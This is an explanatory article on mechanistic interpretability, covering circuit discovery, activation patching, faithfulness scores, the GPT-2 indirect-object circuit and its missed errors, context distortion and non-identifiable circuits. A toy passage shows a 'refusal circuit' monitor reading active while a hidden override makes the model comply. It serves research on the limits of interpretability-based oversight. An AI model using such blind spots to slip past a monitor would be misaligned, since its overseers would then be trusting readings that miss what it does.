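# Why finding a circuit does not establish what a model will do

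## What is a circuit, and how do researchers find one?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a very large arithmetic function. Its numerical settings (the weights) come from automatic training rather than a designer's plan, so even the engineers who built a model cannot look up why it gave a particular answer. Researchers run the trained model, measure and alter the numbers inside it, and try to work out which parts produce which behaviour. A circuit is a small set of these parts, with the connections between them, that appears to produce one particular behaviour.

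Much of the interest in circuits comes from the hope that understanding a model's mechanism will help predict its behaviour on inputs nobody has tested. Ordinary testing shows only what a model does on the inputs somebody thought to try. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave better prediction of behaviour on unfamiliar inputs as one of their reasons for studying mechanisms. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say that mechanistic analysis becomes necessary for some tasks, including safety guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs. Whether a circuit can support such predictions or guarantees depends a good deal on what researchers do when they find one.

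### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the token.

In between, each token position has its own running vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. It starts out as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. The model then passes it through a stack of layers, and every component in those layers reads from the stream and adds its own output back in. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer ℓ as

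h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + MLP output(ℓ)

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns a weight to every position so far, combines information from the heavily weighted ones, and writes the result into the stream. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a high weight. GPT-2 small, an old and tiny OpenAI model used in much of the classic circuit work, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. "Head 9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

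An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector at that position into a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result back to the original length. The entries in the expanded list are the block's neurons. Heads mostly move information between positions, while MLP blocks mostly transform it, and models often seem to retrieve facts in the MLP blocks.

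Circuit research is practical because the formula is a sum. Every component adds to the same stream, so a head in layer 2 can influence a head in layer 9 without the layers between them having to pass anything on. A researcher can also replace one component's contribution and let the rest of the model run as usual. The numbers a component produces while the model processes one input are its activation, and nearly every circuit experiment consists of changing activations and observing how the logits change.

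### Circuits, directions, features and probes

A model can be represented as a graph, with its components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. A circuit is a small part of that graph. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use a deliberately practical definition, under which any small selection of components and connections counts as a circuit if it can do most of what the whole model does on the task. They accept that what counts as the circuit then depends partly on the method used to find it. It also depends on the choice of nodes. Most studies use whole attention heads and MLP blocks, but in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built circuits from single MLP neurons. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or a plural verb.

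Three other terms often turn up next to "circuit", and they refer to different things.

A direction is a line in activation space. An activation with 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and projecting that point onto a line gives a single number. If this number rises and falls with a concept, researchers take the model to represent the concept along that direction. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations to push the output toward or away from the concept.

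A feature is a unit of activation with a meaning a person can name. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the concept and that changing the feature affect the behaviour associated with that concept. Many features are directions in activation space. Researchers often extract them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They do this because single neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated concepts.

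A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to read some property off the activations. It is not part of the model's own computation. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it. A steering experiment on a direction or a feature is such an intervention, but it acts at only one place in the model. A circuit is a more ambitious claim than any of these because it describes a route from the input through named components to the output.

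### The search, step by step

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) sets out the workflow that most circuit studies follow. Researchers first choose a behaviour narrow enough to score. The paper's example is a study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien, who prompted GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". The model almost always continues with a number above 17. The prompts that bring out the behaviour are the discovery prompts. The metric here is the probability the model assigns to numbers above 17 minus the probability it assigns to 17 and below.

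Researchers next need a contrasting prompt that is as close to the original as possible but removes or changes the behaviour. The choice of contrast determines which components the search can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" reveals the components that deal with the landmark, while comparing it with the same words in Italian reveals those that deal with language. The search misses anything that works identically on both prompts. For example, comparing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden as "the leader of" a country will not reveal the components that make the answer a country.

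The researcher then uses activation patching, which takes three runs. The first two run the model on the original ("clean") prompt and the contrasting ("corrupted") prompt, storing every activation. The third repeats one of those runs with a single activation copied in from the other. If the output changes, the component that produced that activation carries some of the difference between the prompts.

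Researchers can copy activations in either direction. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests necessity, or whether the behaviour breaks without the right value there. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests sufficiency, or whether the right value there restores the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests are not symmetric. Suppose component C fires only if both A and B fire. Corrupting either A or B breaks the behaviour, so a necessity test finds both, but restoring only one of them does not bring the behaviour back. Now suppose C fires if either A or B does. Corrupting one alone has no effect because the other still makes C fire, so a necessity test run one component at a time misses both.

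The sufficiency test can also miss components that the model needs. In one hypothetical example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head and one later neuron. Restoring only the neuron's clean activation brings back the answer, because that activation already includes the effects of everything upstream. The head therefore appears unnecessary, even though the model normally needs it to produce the answer.

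Ablation, like activation patching, replaces a component's activation with another value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares the options for that value. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. This is crude because zero has no special meaning inside the network, and later components may rely on the activation's usual average as a constant. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of reference prompts. Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another single input, which makes it the same as activation patching.

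Mean and resample ablation remove the part of a component's output that varies across the reference prompts and keep the part that stays constant. If every reference prompt should be followed by a name, the ablated component can still contribute the information that a name comes next, and the experiment only tests how the model picks which name. So a circuit's task depends partly on the ablation used to test it.

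Mean ablation has drawn criticism because it can put the model into internal states that no real input would produce, disturb the score unpredictably, and remove variation that the model needs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that strange internal states should damage performance much more often than improve it, so the method is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. That seems right as a general tendency but is less reassuring for any one circuit. The paper also tests the reverse, ablating the supposedly relevant parts to confirm that performance collapses.

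With these tools the researcher works backwards from the output, keeps the connections whose removal changes the metric by more than some threshold, and discards the rest. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections at the level of heads and MLP blocks. Conmy and colleagues automated this pruning, and their algorithm kept 68 of them for the greater-than task. (Other automated methods exist, and they do not always agree.)

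What remains is a candidate circuit, which needs testing as a whole. To test sufficiency, the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives. To test necessity, the researcher ablates the circuit and checks whether the behaviour disappears. The necessity test needs a control because removing any large part of a model tends to make it worse at everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating a random set of components of the same size and mix of types. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a fairly demanding standard for strong evidence: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples.

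The usual summary of the sufficiency test is a normalised faithfulness score. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, write it in the common form:

F = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

Each term is the metric averaged over the test prompts. "Circuit" is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and "empty" is the model with every component under study ablated. If the full model averages 3.5, the empty model 0.5 and the circuit 2.9, then F = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty model, and a score of 1 means it matches the full model's average. Arora and colleagues also apply the formula to the model with the circuit itself ablated, where a perfect circuit would score 0.

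F can also exceed 1 because models contain components that push against the correct answer, as *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) notes. A circuit that omits these components can outperform the full model. One automatically discovered circuit that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 1.167. F also depends on the type of ablation. The same published set of 26 heads scored 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resample ablation. Barez and colleagues say that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once.

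### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues identified those 26 heads, which are the standard example in the field. Their task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". John, the subject (S), appears twice, and Mary, the indirect object (IO), appears once.

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. For comparison, they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name repeated and there was no right answer. They took their mean-ablation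 values from these prompts, separately for each template, to keep the grammar constant.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice, and giving the one left over. The circuit does something close to this, with seven groups of heads:

| Group | Heads | What they do on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
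| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first, and record where the repeat is |
| Induction heads | 4 | Arrive at the same position signal by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise her logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names too, but lower their logits |
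| Backup name movers | 8 | Contribute little until somebody ablates the name movers, then take over |

Wang and colleagues found the groups by working backward from the output. They used a finer version of patching that alters the signal along one path and freezes the other heads. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 had the strongest positive effect on the logit difference. They attended mostly to the indirect object, with an average weight of 0.59, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, the researchers passed name tokens through each head's weights, as though the head attended to nothing else. The input name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

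The S-inhibition heads direct the name movers to Mary. When the researchers patched in values from the three-name prompts along the paths from these heads to the name movers, the name movers' attention shifted back towards John. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. With each signal coded as +1 for its normal value and −1 when reversed, the logit difference is roughly 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, so position has the larger effect. When the researchers reversed both signals, the logit difference fell to −3.16, so the model now favoured John about as strongly as it had favoured Mary. This is among the strongest evidence in the field that a mechanism does what its discoverers think it does.

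Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, do the opposite of name movers: they lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, since training penalizes confident errors heavily.

The finished circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference, a plain ratio without the empty baseline in the formula for F. The researchers ablated only attention heads and left every MLP block running. Removing any single MLP block except the one in the first layer did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient when combined with the model's MLP blocks, whose contribution the researchers had not worked out.

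### From a circuit to a prediction

Suppose, then, that a team has located a circuit for some behaviour, with a good faithfulness score and a clean ablation result. It is tempting to go from "we found the circuit" to "we know what the model will do". That step needs six premises:

1. The circuit matches the model case by case, mistakes included, and not only on average.
2. The evidence singles out this circuit from others that would have passed the same tests.
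3. Nothing else in the model produces the behaviour.
4. Nothing else in the model overrides the circuit when it is active.
5. The circuit works the same way on new inputs as it did on the discovery prompts.
6. The circuit's name describes what it does.

The search supports these premises very unevenly. Faithfulness is a ratio of averages, so a circuit could score 1 while being overconfident on some prompts and wrong on others. A pruning algorithm returns one circuit, but Makou and colleagues extracted several different-looking circuits for a single task in a single model. Wang and colleagues were surprised to find the backup name movers, which provide a second route to the answer, while the negative name movers consistently push slightly against it. Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching results apply only to the prompts used to produce them and support no claims about behaviour on other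 inputs.

A component's name can mislead even when every measurement is sound. Induction heads are named for continuing repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, they help to predict B after the next A. In the IOI circuit, induction heads instead supply a position signal to the S-inhibition heads, so someone relying on the name alone would have predicted the wrong role for them.

Not every claim depends on all six premises. "The circuit is active, so the model will act" assumes that nothing overrides the circuit. A second route to the behaviour doesn't weaken this claim, since it could only make the behaviour more likely. "The circuit is gone, so the model will not act" and "the circuit is silent, so the model will not act" both assume that nothing else produces the behaviour, and overrides don't affect them. For inputs that nobody has tried, all three claims also assume that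 the circuit works the same way and that its label is accurate. "This is how the model does it" requires evidence that singles out the circuit. Predicting the model's answer to a particular prompt requires the circuit to match the model case by case.

A toy model makes the difference concrete. It is purely an illustration, and no real network is this simple. The model refuses a request whenever

h + k − g > 0.5

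and otherwise complies. Each letter is 0 or 1. The circuit that researchers have located is h, k is a second route to refusal, and g is an override. On the discovery prompts, which are plainly harmful requests, h = 1. On the contrasting prompts, which are harmless ones, h = 0. On both sets k and g happen to be 0.

| Situation | h | k | g | h + k − g | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery prompt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Refuses |
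| Discovery prompt, h ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Complies |
| New prompt with the override active | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Complies |
| New prompt with the second route active | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refuses |

On the discovery prompts, h passes every test. Ablating h stops the refusals, so it looks necessary. The refusals continue when everything else is ablated, so h also looks sufficient. With the sum as the metric, the faithfulness score is (1 − 0) / (1 − 0), a perfect 1. The label "refusal circuit" is fair too, because h pushes towards refusal by the same amount on every input.

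On a request where h = g = 1, the circuit is fully active and a monitor attached to it reads 1, but the model complies. On another request, h = 0 and k = 1, and the model refuses without the circuit, as it would if h had been removed.

The original experiments could not have revealed k or g, however carefully researchers ran them, because both are 0 on the discovery prompts and the contrasting prompts. Zeroing them, replacing them with their averages or swapping their values between runs just replaces 0 with 0. Only a prompt that switches one of them on could reveal it.

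## Does a circuit that scores well reproduce what the model does?

A faithfulness score is computed from averages, so it cannot show whether a circuit matches the model on individual prompts. To check this directly, researchers can run the circuit and the full model on the same prompts and compare each pair of answers. Zhang and colleagues did this for a range of published and automatically discovered circuits, and most reproduced the model's correct answers far better than its mistakes.

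### Successes and errors, counted separately

For every prompt, the researchers fixed a list of possible answers and took the one with the highest logit as the choice. On IOI, the list has two entries, the indirect object and the subject. They sorted the prompts by whether the full model chose correctly and calculated two percentages. Correct agreement is the share of the model's correct answers that the circuit also gives. Error agreement is the share of the model's mistakes for which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

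GPT-2 small makes only 884 mistakes on 100,000 IOI test prompts. The researchers tested the 26 published heads and three kinds of automatically discovered circuit. ACDC is the pruning algorithm of Conmy and colleagues. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Edge Pruning trains an on/off gate for each connection.

| IOI circuit | F, mean ablation | Error agreement, mean ablation | Error agreement, resample ablation |
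|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 26 heads | 0.956 | 15.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 41.7% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 1.486 | 11.4% | 17.6% |

Under mean ablation, all of these circuits matched between 97.3% and 99.5% of the model's correct answers. The published circuit reproduced 15.2% of the model's errors, whereas a coin flip between the two names would reproduce about half. On the rest of the errors, the circuit gave the correct name. It therefore describes a way of solving the task but does little to explain why GPT-2 small sometimes fails at it.

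All three automated methods searched for circuits that matched the full model's output probabilities, whether the model was right or wrong, and none rewarded correct answers.

Some arithmetic shows how a good average can coexist with this. In a second test set of 26,000 prompts, the model made 225 errors. The published circuit had a correct agreement of 99.34% and an error agreement of 14.22%:

| | Prompts | Circuit agrees with the model |
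|---|---|---|
| Model correct | 25,775 | about 25,605 |
| Model wrong | 225 | 32 |
| All | 26,000 | about 25,637, or 98.6% |

(The rates from the larger test set give about 98.8%.) If the circuit had reproduced none of the errors, its overall agreement would have dropped by only about 0.1 percentage points. Comparing accuracy wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the circuit gives the wrong name on about 202 prompts, close to the model's 225, even though both are wrong on only 32 of the same prompts.

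The average logit difference is even less sensitive. Suppose the circuit's logit difference is too high by 2 on each of the 225 errors, enough to turn many narrow mistakes into correct answers. This raises the mean over 26,000 prompts by 450 / 26,000, or about 0.017, compared with the model's average of roughly 3.5.

### Rare errors and close calls

The IOI average looks so good because errors are rare, but the gap also appears where errors are common. In the docstring task, a four-layer transformer has to name the next argument in a Python function's documentation, and it gets about 35% of the test prompts wrong. The published docstring circuit has an almost perfect faithfulness score of 1.017 under mean ablation, but it matches only 35.8% of the model's errors, compared with 77.1% of its correct answers.

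Similarly, Google's Gemma-2 2B wrongly answered 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit, which were multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections still preserved 80.3% of the correct choices and 54.4% of the wrong ones.

Circuits may reproduce a model's errors less often than its correct answers because models often make mistakes on close calls, where two answers have nearly equal logits. Any imperfect copy of a model will flip more of its close calls than its confident answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a correct answer on which the model's top two logits were about equally far apart. This narrowed several of the gaps between agreement on correct answers and agreement on errors, and reversed one. On ARC-Challenge, a circuit containing 2% of the connections in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B agreed with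 the model on 80.0% of all its correct answers but only 46.7% of the matched ones. It agreed on 54.9% of the errors, so it was bad at close calls generally and had no special difficulty with errors.

On IOI, matching made much less difference. The published circuit agreed with 94.9% of the model's matched correct answers and 14.8% of its matched errors. After matching, all the other IOI circuits also agreed with the model more often on correct answers than on errors.

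One docstring circuit, found with EAP-IG, reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers under mean ablation, and 66.3% of both under resample ablation. So cutting a model down to a circuit does not inevitably make it worse at reproducing errors than correct answers. But this circuit's faithfulness score under mean ablation, 0.651, was the lowest of the docstring circuits. Anyone choosing by faithfulness would have preferred the published circuit, which reproduces about half as many errors. The result also depends on the ablation method. When the researchers replaced the missing parts with constants trained to imitate the full model, the two rates differed by about 30 percentage points.

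### What the IOI circuit leaves out

Giving errors half of the total weight in the search raised ACDC's average error agreement on IOI from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Putting omitted heads back into the published circuit worked better.

They searched all 144 heads at 25 kinds of token position for additions that would reproduce more of the model's errors without losing many correct answers. The final extension added 63 head-and-position pairs to the original 26. On the 26,000 held-out prompts, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% where the model was wrong and fell from 99.34% to 98.93% where it was right. The extended circuit matched 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers, a net gain of only 31 prompts, again about 0.1 percentage points.

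The controls make this result more convincing. Random extensions with the same structure reached an error agreement of between 17.3% and 41.3%. A constant push towards the repeated name, which is always the wrong answer on IOI, reproduced only 20.4% of the errors when tuned to the same correct agreement. This suggests that the new heads do more than push the output towards that name. However, the extension more than triples the number of head-and-position pairs, and on a fresh set of 5,200 prompts correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point that the researchers had decided to tolerate.

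They also traced the cause of some of the mistakes. In one prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and Courtney gives a bone to somebody. The correct answer is Sara, but the model prefers Courtney. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object, "bone", and this changes the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. The researchers replaced this information with what the heads would have read from the word "snack". This corrected 107 of the 137 recovered errors. When they repeated the substitution while holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So the object influences which name the model prefers, although a person would ignore it and none of the seven groups in the published circuit has the role of reading it.

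A second route runs through five heads in the model's first layer, which alter how the model represents the indirect object's name before the name movers attend to it. Copying only this change into the original circuit's name movers reproduced 35 of the 137 mistakes. For the S-inhibition route, copying the changed signal into the original circuit reproduced 120. The circuit's heads can evidently make the model's mistakes when they receive the right inputs. They don't make them in the standard test because it replaces the parts of the model that supply those inputs.

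### Earlier warnings about averages

Researchers had already found signs of both problems in 2024. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst cases instead of the average. For each of the published IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, making a million pairs. They measured how far the circuit's output probabilities were from the model's using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

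Even in its ten worst cases, the greater-than circuit gave the same top answer as the model. The IOI circuit's worst cases often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers guessed that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts and become active in romantic ones. The object-reading heads that Zhang and colleagues later restored fit this guess, but their experiments do not identify which property of the object matters.

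The docstring circuit failed in a different way. Seven of its ten worst cases used the same replacement prompt, which had an argument called "file". The circuit then predicted "file", which wasn't in the prompt it was supposed to complete. This test was harsher than the original one, because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let the two prompts differ in more ways than the circuit's discoverers had. Still, the circuit's answer came from the replacement prompt, which was supposed to neutralise the rest of the model.

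Even a million pairs are only a sample. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts by observing that small changes to an input can break the agreement between a circuit and its model. It aims for a stricter standard, a proof that when fixed values replace the parts omitted from the circuit, its outputs stay within a stated tolerance of the model's over a whole continuous region around the tested points.

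Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, took a statistical approach. They put six circuits through three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other about half the time.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, what is left should perform in a way that is statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
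- Minimality: every connection in the circuit should matter.

The two circuits from models that researchers had built from known programs passed all three tests. None of the four circuits from trained models passed the equivalence test. The circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the other two tests, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and greater-than circuits passed none. About half of the connections in the greater-than circuit could be removed without reducing its faithfulness.

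Shi and colleagues found the IOI and greater-than circuits significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so these circuits do capture something important. But they don't fully reproduce the model's behavior, even on familiar kinds of prompts, and they fail in further ways on unfamiliar prompt formats.

### The score depends on the ablation

Other choices besides mean or resample ablation also affect a faithfulness score. Miller and colleagues re-scored the published IOI circuit with small variations on the original method. Wang and colleagues had obtained 87% by mean-ablating whole heads, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads produced much higher scores. With the token positions kept separate, which is closest to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described, the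 median was well above 100%. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a higher figure than averaging first and then calculating the percentage.

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. A circuit that scored 87% in one laboratory might have looked unconvincing in another, whose researchers might then have added or removed different connections.

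A toy example in the same paper suggests that there often isn't one right ablation method. The example is a tiny transformer that a compiler produced from a known program. One of its connections carries only information about each token's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information and breaks the model, so the connection seems to belong in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary. Both results are correct, because zero ablation tests whether the model needs the information at all, while resample ablation tests whether the model needs it to vary between inputs.

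Miller and colleagues also found that the score varied widely between individual prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced such outliers mostly to the division in the formula. For each prompt, the formula divides the difference between circuit and model by the size of the model's own effect, so when that effect is close to zero, a tiny difference becomes an enormous percentage. The undivided difference tended to be smaller on those prompts. This is a good reason to discount the outliers, but it doesn't explain the missing errors, because error agreement compares answers directly, without this division.

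### Context distortion

Much of this stems from a difficulty with testing any part of a network separately. The retained components compute new activations from a residual stream that contains replacement values for the ablated parts, so they no longer operate under the conditions of the intact model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They worry that a circuit may score highly because it works well with the replacement values, and that researchers will then choose it over a circuit that behaves more like the model.

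To test this, they compared pairs of circuits of the same size. For each circuit S they calculated two numbers. F(S) is a faithfulness score, in this case the negative of the average KL divergence from the full model. Q(S) is the share of separate test prompts on which the circuit gives the model's own answer. Call the circuit with the higher Q the better one, B, and the other the worse one, W. Faithfulness misranks the pair when

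Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

For example, circuit B might match the model on 95% of the test prompts and circuit W on 90%, while W has the higher faithfulness score. A researcher who chose the circuit with the higher score would keep the one that matches the model less often.

Geng and colleagues first made their own candidate circuits by swapping parts of published circuits for other parts of the same model, which ruled out search algorithms as a cause of any errors. On the greater-than task, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of the pairs of edited circuits when the replacement values came from other prompts. When the replacement values were zeros, it misranked 53.4% of the same pairs, about as many as random guessing would. In those misranked pairs, the circuit ranked higher was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average.

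Avoiding zero ablation does not always make faithfulness scores more reliable. In comparisons between the published IOI circuit and edited versions of it, faithfulness misranked 33.9% of the pairs under mean ablation and only 3.9% under zero ablation.

They then examined circuits that four automated methods had discovered in trained language models. Under resample ablation, misranking rates ranged from 13.2% to 24.4% across the methods. Scores based on logits or probabilities instead of the KL divergence did about as badly.

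The average loss from choosing the wrong circuit was only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, so many of the misranked circuits must have been nearly equal in quality. The tests used 100 prompts with three replacement prompts each, so on IOI one percentage point is three answers out of 300. The loss under resample ablation looks modest, and the large losses come mainly from the other kinds of ablation.

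A more basic reservation is that Q is also subject to context distortion. Its target is the intact model's answer, but the circuit has to run with something in place of the missing parts, and Geng and colleagues always used resample ablation for this. Part of the jump from 4.4% to 53.4% shows that zero ablation and resample ablation rank circuits differently, which doesn't by itself prove that resampling is right. On greater-than, Q also counts any valid later year as a success, whether or not the model would have chosen it.

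Some evidence supports this measure. The published IOI circuit scores 99% on it, and scores generally fall as more of a published circuit is swapped out. But Zhang and colleagues, also using resample ablation, found that the circuit's 26 published heads matched only 91.2% of the model's correct answers. The two groups used different prompts and represented the circuit differently, and those choices can change the result a great deal. In one benchmark model, Geng and colleagues needed 587 connections to reproduce a circuit whose published graph lists 30, because the original test had kept every output of each retained component.

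The best evidence for context distortion comes from a repair experiment. The researchers selected 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had misranked on two separate sets of prompts. They left both circuits in each pair unchanged but restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections. This corrected the ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 in which the original replacement signals had come from other prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections was enough, and this typically involved 17 connections.

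Only the inputs from outside had changed, so they must have been affecting the ranking. The researchers chose the pairs and allowed up to 50 attempts at each, so the figure of 96 is not an estimate of how often context distortion causes misranking in general. They did require each repair to work on held-out prompts as well. The restored signals may also have given a circuit information that it could not have computed.

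A component's effect can stay nearly the same when its context changes, though. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) tested whether changing an earlier S-inhibition head in the IOI circuit alters a name mover's effect on the logits. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, and a repeat on 24 new prompts met criteria they had set in advance. They treat the result as exploratory. Because they held the name mover's output fixed, the experiment shows only that a given output has a stable effect on the answer. It doesn't show that the head would still produce that output when its inputs change, which is the main worry about context distortion.

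Replaced signals can also produce the right answer by a route the model never normally uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that interventions often push activations outside the range that real inputs produce, and gave artificial examples in which this activated hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for such pathways in language models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of them. In the more recent Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task and one type of intervention, an intervention deliberately kept away from the model's main signal. Their check examines neurons one at a time, so it can miss a pathway in which each activation is normal but the combination is not.

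Hidden pathways are probably a minor concern in the small models where most of the classic circuits were found. Context distortion is harder to dismiss, and Geng and colleagues do not settle how to isolate a circuit without causing it.

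## Does the evidence single out one circuit?

Even if researchers solved these testing problems and found a circuit that matched the model's answer on every prompt they tried, another circuit made of different components might match every answer too. The tests would then give no reason to prefer either circuit. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if only one value fits the available data. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, neither number is identifiable, and checking the sum more carefully won't help.

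Conversely, one circuit may turn up for many unrelated tasks, and then we learn little from it about how the model does any particular one.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it on XOR, the logic function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. With inputs A and B, it could compute "A or B" and "A and B", then return 1 if only the first is true. It could also compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then return 1 if either is true. To explain the trained network mechanistically, researchers have to identify which steps it uses and which neurons carry them out.

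The researchers first worked from circuits to algorithms. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they listed the ways of labelling its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. This produced 45,543 labellings, or about 536 per circuit.

They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that might implement them. They tested each placement with interchange interventions, which change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network by patching, and check that the two outputs still agree. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements in the network.

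Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit with one interpretation. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the count, up to about four functions.

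XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from some noise the researchers added, so a perfect score on it is a weak requirement. Many of the 85 circuits could behave differently on other inputs. A language task has far more inputs that could rule out candidate circuits, but a language model also has far more components that could form them. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, although those layers were about as small as the XOR network. They accept that large language models may be different, but think anyone who believes this should show why.

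### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five models from Pythia, an open family of language models whose training text is public. The models ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was copying. If a text contains A B C D and later A B C, the model should predict D. This rule is the same for all tokens, so the researchers changed only how common the tokens were in the training text. They drew three fresh samples for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. Running ACDC on every combination of model and sample produced 75 circuits.

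The models showed some signs of handling rare and common words differently. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer tokens were bigger, and in all five models, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In the largest model it averaged 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Repeating the search on new samples from the same band changed the circuit almost as much as switching bands did.

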